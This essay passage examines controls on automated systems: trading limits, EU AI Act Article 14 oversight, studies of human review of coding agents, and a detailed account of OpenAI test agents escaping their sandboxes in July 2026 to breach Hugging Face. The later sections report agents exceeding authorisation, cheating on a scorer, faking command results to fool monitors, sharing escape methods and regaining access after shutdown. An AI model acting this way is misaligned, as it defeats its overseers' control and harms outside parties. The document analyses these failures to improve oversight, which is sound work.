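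The fund cannot raise its own limit, because *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the financial checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker chooses the amount and can change it, but it must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds without giving a figure, much as the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgement. Unlike the Pentagon, a broker faces an outside regulator that can penalise it for choosing badly. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

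Exchanges add circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone when prices move too far. After the flash crash, American exchanges began halting trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. They have since replaced this rule with price bands that move with the market. If the index falls 20% in a day, trading stops across the market. Trading firms can't opt out of these halts.

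European rules begin earlier, by requiring authorisation before an algorithm is switched on. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a British copy of an EU regulation kept by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires a firm to set out how it will test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment.

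The regulation's chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires the firm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader or client, so that it can find the faulty program without shutting down everything else. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, calls the function essential when an algorithm goes wrong but does not require a single button that cancels every order.

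Cancelling a program's orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and it achieves little if the program immediately sends more. Exchanges can therefore also suspend a member's access, and they can cancel its orders if the member is technically unable to. The FCA Handbook lists these powers in a related regulation.

| Control | Who sets it | Who can change or override it | What happens when it trips |
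|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital threshold | The broker | The broker, but not its customer | The broker's computer rejects the order |
| Circuit breaker | The exchange, under rules that regulators oversee | No trading firm | Trading pauses for everyone |
| Test before deployment | The trading firm | The person who authorises deployment | The algorithm stays off the market |
| Kill function | The trading firm | The firm, or in some cases the exchange | Unexecuted orders disappear, but completed trades stand |

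### How well the limits work

It is hard to measure how often these controls prevent an accident, because a rejected order usually leaves no public trace. One exception is a mistake at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, a trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

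The blocks prevented most of the possible damage, but the bank had no reason to sell $189 billion of shares in a day and should have set a lower limit. The trader had also dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all the alerts in it. A hard limit would have rejected the whole order instead of letting the person who had just made the mistake decide whether to proceed.

The sale caused a brief crash in Nordic share prices. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* links that crash to a review of pre-trade controls that ESMA and national regulators carried out in 2024. ESMA (2026) published guidance in February because national regulators still differed in how they supervised these controls and the testing of algorithms. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the guidance is not binding.

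Inspectors at FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, have found similar weaknesses. Its *Market Access Rule* describes firms with unreasonable thresholds and firms that didn't ensure temporary increases were reversed. *Market Access* describes some firms that let a trading platform set their limits and were not sure what those limits were. A machine enforces whatever limit it is given, so a limit raised for one busy afternoon can stay too high for months if nobody lowers it.

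Pauses can also interrupt legitimate price movements. According to an industry paper submitted to a CFTC committee, prices naturally move sharply when important news arrives, and controls should not keep them from reaching a new level. A circuit breaker is triggered by the size of a price movement, whether the cause is a broken program or a real disaster. This seems a good reason to keep pauses short, since a five-second halt does investors very little harm if the alarm was false.

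### AI in trading

ESMA's 2026 guidance also covers the growing use of AI in trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading remains algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as an algorithm determines any relevant part of the order. If an AI model suggests a price and a trader clicks to accept it, the firm must still follow the rules on testing and kill functions. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon can avoid the senior review if an operator selects its targets. ESMA's approach is safer where people approve suggestions by habit.

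A threshold works as well on an AI model as on a simpler program, because the broker's computer needs to check only the order's size and price. Testing an AI model is harder. A firm must test an algorithm again after a substantial update, but a model that keeps learning from the market can change considerably without anyone installing a new version.

Limits on individual firms may also fail to prevent harm from many orders that are each acceptable on their own. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that AI models at different firms might take similar positions and all sell at once. It also said that a model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and act to cause it. Every order could be within its broker's threshold. A circuit breaker might limit the resulting crash, but only after it had begun.

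### Why an AI agent is harder to limit

The trading rules work because people choose the limits in advance and a separate computer enforces them after the trading program makes a decision, so the limits hold even if the program goes wrong. The same approach works well for some of an AI agent's tasks. For example, if a company's agent pays refunds to customers, the payment system can reject any refund above $200 and stop all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000.

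In a market, the broker can express nearly every danger as an amount of money, which a computer can add up and compare with a threshold in a fraction of a second. Most of what an agent does has no equivalent of an order's price and size. The refund agent may also write to customers, and an email containing someone else's medical records can be as short as a harmless one. A limit of 100 emails an hour would stop a flood of messages but would not stop that single email.

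Orders can also reach a market by only a few routes. An order for a listed share normally has to pass through a broker and an exchange, and the law holds the broker responsible for everything sent under its name. An agent on the open internet might use a web browser, an email account, a command line and a dozen outside services, each run by a different company. Its owner can force all of this traffic through one computer and inspect it. That is worth doing, but the computer would have to judge from a command's content whether it is dangerous, which is much harder than checking an order against a numerical limit. Inspection also would not cover agents that other people run, and no body has a power over the internet like an exchange's power to suspend a member.

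Finally, an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade because it has a record of both sides and authority over both. This remedy is limited even in markets, as Knight had to bear its losses. If an agent publishes a customer database, nobody has that kind of authority over the copies.

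## Human oversight of AI agents under the EU AI Act

European trading firms must be able to cancel an algorithm's orders immediately. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly requires that a person be able to stop AI systems it classes as high-risk. But Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, sets no numerical limits like a broker's credit threshold, so it depends much more than the trading rules do on the person watching the system.

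### The five paragraphs of Article 14

An employer might use an AI agent to read job applications, email referees and rank candidates, with a recruiter supervising it. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so Article 14 will apply. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the agent, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". The provider can build safeguards into the agent, specify steps for the employer to take, or do both.

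Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the recruiter to do:

- understand what the agent can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the agent's output correctly;
- decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the agent to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

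The recruiter doesn't have to approve each email or ranking, so an agent with a human on the loop can comply. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The power to override helps only if the recruiter notices a mistake. For example, she can restore a good candidate whom the agent ranked last out of 400 only if she reads that far down the ranking.

Compliance Kit's guide for businesses, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, explains that the employer, which the Act calls the deployer, has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty sets a minimum time for checking a decision or a maximum number of agents per person.

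The clause on automation bias requires very little. A provider could put a warning in the manual, and the recruiter could read it and still accept the rankings out of habit. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias. It also says courts and regulators will probably have trouble enforcing a duty about awareness.

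Paragraph 5 is stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, national or EU law can waive it for police, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match is most likely to get someone arrested or turned away.

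### When the rule applies, and to which agents

No company has had to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed it. Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in recruitment, credit assessment and policing, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It will apply to AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

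Some older systems have longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists deadlines of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities and the end of 2030 for components of the EU's large shared databases.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. Apart from regulated products, the Act lists eight areas in which an agent can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that writes ordinary software, answers a manager's email or orders office supplies is outside all of them. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover the loitering munition either.

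In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which close some obvious loopholes. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a provider can't escape the high-risk category by adding a human supervisor, because high-risk systems must have human supervision to comply. Dividing recruitment work among several small agents doesn't help either, since regulators would assess them together. The guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the Commission expects national authorities to follow them.

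An employer might also set up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the employer then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The employer would have to design effective oversight for an agent that another company built.

The Act's risk classification leaves a large gap for agents. An agent that can only rank applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent with full access to a company's servers usually isn't, even though it could delete every customer record within a minute.

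### Can people do the supervising?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, including the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. He adds that if supervision doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever was supervising.

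Some of Green's evidence comes from the police. In London, officers checking live facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief had said the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system were more responsible than the detective in the case.

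The remedies these policies usually prescribe also work less well than expected. American judges often override algorithms that assess whether a defendant is safe to release, but mostly to detain more people. In several studies, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust the output more, even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that human oversight isn't the Act's only safeguard. Paragraph 2 concerns the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by having a person oversee it. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight replaces better engineering, but it does less to address blame, because an employer can still blame the recruiter who had the power to override the system.

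Some of the evidence on human supervisors is encouraging. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and others in which people used advice better after first committing to their own answer. He doubts that such methods can solve the problem, since governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, who then have to check it.

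A more practical reply is to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly trials of how well people oversee a system. For the recruitment agent, a checklist might confirm that the stop button exists. In a trial, testers might plant 50 bad rankings among the real ones and count how many the recruiter corrects.

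Green would probably welcome the trial. He wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. The Act doesn't require public approval, but a regulator could ask for the evidence. His criticism applies most strongly to people who judge one prediction after another, and less to stopping an agent that is visibly deleting the wrong files, which takes attention but little expertise.

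### How people supervise coding agents

Most data on supervision comes from coding agents, which Article 14 will rarely cover. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, and took this as a sign of active monitoring. The higher rate doesn't show that people were catching dangerous actions, however. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow or doing too much.

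People also supervised hard tasks less closely. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The median Claude Code turn, the period it works between stops, lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask is useful when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but it offers no protection when the agent is confidently wrong.

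These figures come from one company's customers. The true shares are probably lower, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified cases as having human involvement when there was none.

Anthropic also ran an experiment before it made automatic checking the default. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, and approving the command had no effect. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

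Adding a person to the software barely helped. The software missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than engineers on a live system. Anthropic also has data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those checked automatically. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

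Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent tests and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Review when the work triples

The other way to supervise a coding agent is to check its finished work. Programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

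The company reached the goal in ten months. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, so the falling percentages don't necessarily mean that reviewers stopped caring. Volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and 21% of that is about two-thirds more commented reviews than before, slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

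Code quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets, and developers there chose when to start using the tools.

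Automated code review may not ease the burden on the remaining human reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up. It also quotes one company's instruction to its agents that humans must not review the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often steered the agent instead of independently checking what it had written.

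### How many reviewers a thousand agents need

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 agents day and night, and each acts every 30 seconds, for a total of 120,000 actions an hour. If a person spends one minute reviewing each action, the company needs 2,000 reviewers working at all times. If software refers only 1% of actions to people and lets the rest through, people review 1,200 actions an hour, which takes 20 reviewers.

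Suppose that one action in 100,000 is harmful, that the software refers 95% of harmful actions to reviewers, and that the reviewers catch 80% of those.

| | Harmful actions per day |
|---|---|
| Attempted by the agents | 28.8 |
| Missed by the software | 1.4 |
| Referred, but approved by a reviewer | 5.5 |
| Carried out in total | 6.9 |

About seven harmful actions a day get through, most of them because a reviewer approved them. The assumption that reviewers refuse 80% of harmful referrals is also probably too high. Only about one referral in a thousand is harmful, so each reviewer sees one roughly every 17 hours of work and should approve all the others. Each reviewer handles 60 referrals an hour, which is already past the point at which Anthropic's testers were refusing only 5% of dangerous commands. If the 20 reviewers also refused only 5%, about 27 harmful actions a day would get through,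 and they would prevent little more than one.

The company could instead block everything the software flags. Only 1.4 harmful actions a day would then get through, but nearly 29,000 harmless ones would be blocked. The reviewers' main job is therefore to approve harmless actions that the software flagged, though they also let some harmful ones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful actions are, since misfiling seven invoices a day would be a nuisance but deleting seven databases could close the company.

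### Regulating agents by how long they act alone

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that this threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because much of an agent's ability to plan comes from the computation it does while running. It would be difficult to measure that computation instead, because agents can share the work or reuse stored results, and it may be unclear where one run ends.

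Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. His simplest rule is that an agent may take T consecutive actions if there is good evidence that any sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk. A regulator satisfied with sequences of 99 actions could allow 100, study the results, and then consider 101. He is mainly worried about agents that could threaten human survival, and he would prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions until someone can show they are safe.

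This proposal is appealing because an agent can record its own actions, so nobody has to define every dangerous state of the world. A time limit on a loitering munition is similar in this respect. The proposed limit would also cover the coding agents that Article 14 omits.

But the number of actions is a weak measure of harm. Osogami assumes that each single action is harmless because developers can exclude the dangerous ones. That is realistic for an agent with a short list of tools, but not for one that can run any command, since a single command can erase a disk or start a program that takes thousands more steps. He also warns that agents may behave well during tests and differently afterwards, which weakens the evidence his rule relies on. And if a thousand agents may each take 50 actions before anyone checks, they can take 50,000 in total, unless the regulator counts them together.

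The limit would also require human reviewers. If every agent in the invented company had to stop after 50 actions, there would be 2,400 reviews an hour, which would take 200 people at five minutes per review. They would see a connected piece of work instead of a single command, which would probably make mistakes easier to recognise, but any damage would already have happened.

Anthropic opposes laws that require a person to approve every action an agent takes, and says it is too early to prescribe any particular form of human involvement. It would ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so this position serves its interests, but its experiment gives it a fairly strong case against requiring such approval.

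### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

A company could require approval only for irreversible actions and let agents do the rest under automatic checks. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. If the same share applied to the thousand agents, people would need to review 960 actions an hour, which would take 16 reviewers if each action took one minute, or 48 if it took three. This costs about as much as the first scheme, but reviewers spend their time on mistakes that can't be undone, while someone still has to find and reverse the other mistakes.

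Software has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the command alone may not show this. Resetting a folder of code, for example, destroys any work the programmer hasn't saved, so Anthropic's automated check first examines the state of the folder. It also checks whether code is going to a private or a public site, since publication is hard to reverse.

Companies can make more of an agent's actions reversible. An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days, provided the agent cannot change either setting. People then need to approve only the actions that remain irreversible, such as large payments or publishing customer data.

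Even when approval requests are rare, an "approve" button is not enough, since Anthropic's testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands early in their sessions. Before an agent deletes a database, the system could make the reviewer type the database's name and confirm from a separate screen that a backup exists. These checks would fail if the agent could bypass the approval step, so the control that blocks the command has to sit outside the agent, like a broker's check on orders.

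## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had tried to keep them off the internet. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face or knew they were doing it.

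### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

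OpenAI started a new round of tests on 7 July, with tens of thousands of agents. By the next day, some had reached the internet through flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. They also used the service to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. The investigators attribute about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use.

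On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. They copied some private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July.

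On 16 July, Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that it didn't know which model the system used, and that it had informed law enforcement. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking about its own data.

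On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and a day later it concluded that they had probably attacked Hugging Face. It learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had taken and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It first described the main model as a more capable "pre-release" one (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*), but later said that it had never intended to release that model. OpenAI and METR published their full reports on 26 August.

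### What the agents were looking for

The models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read why agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), presents the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but think most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

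The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined at least partly for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 at least partly for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. AI agents did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. The two motives also overlap, because an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

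Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate valid flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

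The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it amounted to manipulating a person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

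A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits the records, which show that agents took data and gained access but did not destroy Hugging Face's systems. An attack can still do serious harm without being intended to.

### Who decided what

People at OpenAI built the agents, set up and started the test, and chose the practice programs in ExploitGym as targets. Agents chose Hugging Face on their own because they inferred that it might hold material about the test.

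No person approved the attack either, but agents sometimes waited for approval from one another. One asked the rest to hold back while it prepared to copy data, and others waited for its signal. Another agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would go beyond its instructions. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The system therefore had an approval step, but nobody responsible for the consequences was part of it.

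People at OpenAI could have stopped the attack but didn't know about it, and Hugging Face's staff finally ended it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, though the outlet expected questions about liability. Without intent, it is hard to blame one person, as Sparrow argued about autonomous weapons, but much easier to hold the company responsible for starting the test and deciding how to contain it.

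### Whether the four controls held

Supply control was almost irrelevant to the attack. OpenAI lawfully owned the models and had lawful access to the computers, and only a few of its staff could use the research model. However, a restriction on access hindered the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers.

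Authorisation control applied only at the start of the run. OpenAI had paused its cyber tests after an earlier incident and approved their restart on 7 July, but no person had to approve later actions. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which another model reviews actions that need extra permissions, and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests, and flagging an action stops it only if the reviewer or a person then blocks it.

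The main pre-set limit, the restriction on internet access, failed. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a service that could reach the internet. Many sandboxes shared the same login for it. Unlike a broker's check on orders, this service had to handle many kinds of request, and agents found several previously unknown flaws in how it did so. ExploitGym's instructions also required each agent to use only the specified flaw, but no separate system enforced this rule, so it worked only if the agent chose to obey.

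OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, because they were running on computers it controlled. Staff had several chances to do so.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access during training | The team that saw this did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July incident |
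| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared software service, which had crashed | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the flaw they knew about and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

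Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The decision of 27 June looks like the worst mistake, because staff had already traced the activity to the test and knew that agents were using the software service to communicate. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI could have started another, but it would have given staff time to ask why agents that were meant to be isolated were communicating with each other.

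An accident shows how effective stopping the agents could have been. At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but think an outside process probably ended the runs. The attack then slowed considerably, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

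Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. Between that day's alert and the start of the shutdown hours later, agents also read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. There was also no single way to shut down every model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all activity by that family of research models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

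### Locks that the agent works against

A control on an AI agent has to hold even when it obstructs the agent's goal, whereas a nuclear warhead never works against its permissive action link. An agent may try to get around a control without resenting it or wanting freedom. In May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break through a network restriction simply because it couldn't download the files it needed to finish a spreadsheet.

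Large numbers of agents make this much worse. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a limit. A company that tested even a hundred agents would probably conclude that the limit worked. If 20,000 agents each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the successful agent can post its method on a message board, all the others can get past the limit too.

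Adding a second limit, the usual answer, helps much less when agents share discoveries. If the same agent had to get past both limits in a single attempt, the chance that any of the 20,000 would get out would fall to about one in 5,000. But if agents share discoveries, all 20,000 can work on the second limit once one of them has got past the first, and the chance that both eventually fail is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 75%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, but they suggest that several layers of defence are valuable against agents mainly because each takes time to get through, which gives someone a chance to notice and stop the run.

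In early July, OpenAI closed the flaw that had given agents control of the software service, removed the shared login from new tests and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. This would have been a reasonable repair after an ordinary breakdown, but agents were back on the internet through a different flaw within about a day of the restart. They had set up a new message board by that evening.

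Training had also rewarded the behaviour that the limits were meant to prevent. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and received a high score, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing for flaws became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

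Agents also tried to falsify the records that people would use to check them. According to Wijk and colleagues, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command results, which were meant to fool a scorer the agents imagined. The examples they found were small, easily spotted tests. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see, which seems hard to reconcile with the transcripts. By comparison, a dishonest officer could alter a drone's engagement log, or a crash could destroy it, but the drone doesn't try to edit it.

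The contrast with warheads has limits, since the agents were not fighting their human overseers in particular. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people, although they used AI to search for it and may have missed some. Security engineers have also spent decades defending systems against people who try to get in, so controlling an agent may be more like stopping a burglar than securing a bomb.

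### Other cases

Agents also went beyond their instructions in tests other than OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. At that rate, a company that ran a thousand similar tests should expect around 80 with at least one such action. The count doesn't show how serious the actions were, but unlike the story of a single attack, it includes the 112 runs that had none.

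The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described incidents in which its agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. A quirk of one OpenAI model is therefore unlikely to fully explain the attack. The reports don't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, because many involve tests that push models unusually hard.

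### A failure of ordinary security?

One can describe the incident without mentioning the agents' goals. A company ran dangerous software, switched off safeguards, gave the software a path to the internet by mistake, ignored alarms and restarted it after a partial repair. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a group that monitors security threats, takes roughly this view. It describes the operator as using known methods with new speed and autonomy. It recommends familiar measures, such as isolating any system that runs code, granting only the access a task needs and using credentials that expire quickly.

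In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a more general version of this position. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly but remained tools under human control. They argue that people can rely on audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and restricted access for safety, as they do with other hazardous technologies, rather than mainly on giving a model the right goals. They consider a catastrophe caused by a model's misaligned goals a much more speculative risk than accidents or misuse.

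Much of the evidence suggests that the model alone did not determine what happened. The shared login, the software service's internet connection and the decision to continue after 27 June were all human choices, and better ones were available. The agents' surroundings also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses in its coding product, and found that attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate.

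Other evidence fits less well. A badly contained program normally leaks through whatever gap happens to exist, but these agents looked for gaps, found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and divided the work among hundreds of copies that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for others. A security team that planned for a faulty program would have underestimated this. Even a hundredfold reduction in attempts may not be enough when there are tens of thousands of agents and one agent's discovery can spread to the rest.

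Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger case on the remedy, because nothing in the reports suggests that ordinary security measures were useless, and several were missing. But engineers have to design those measures for an intelligent opponent, even when the system is their own product, and they also have to look at what its training rewards. The attack doesn't show whether really good containment would hold against such agents, because OpenAI didn't have it. A better test would be to give the same agents the same impossible tasks in an environment that independent experts had secured beforehand, and count how many got out.

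### Pauses, monitoring and outside checks

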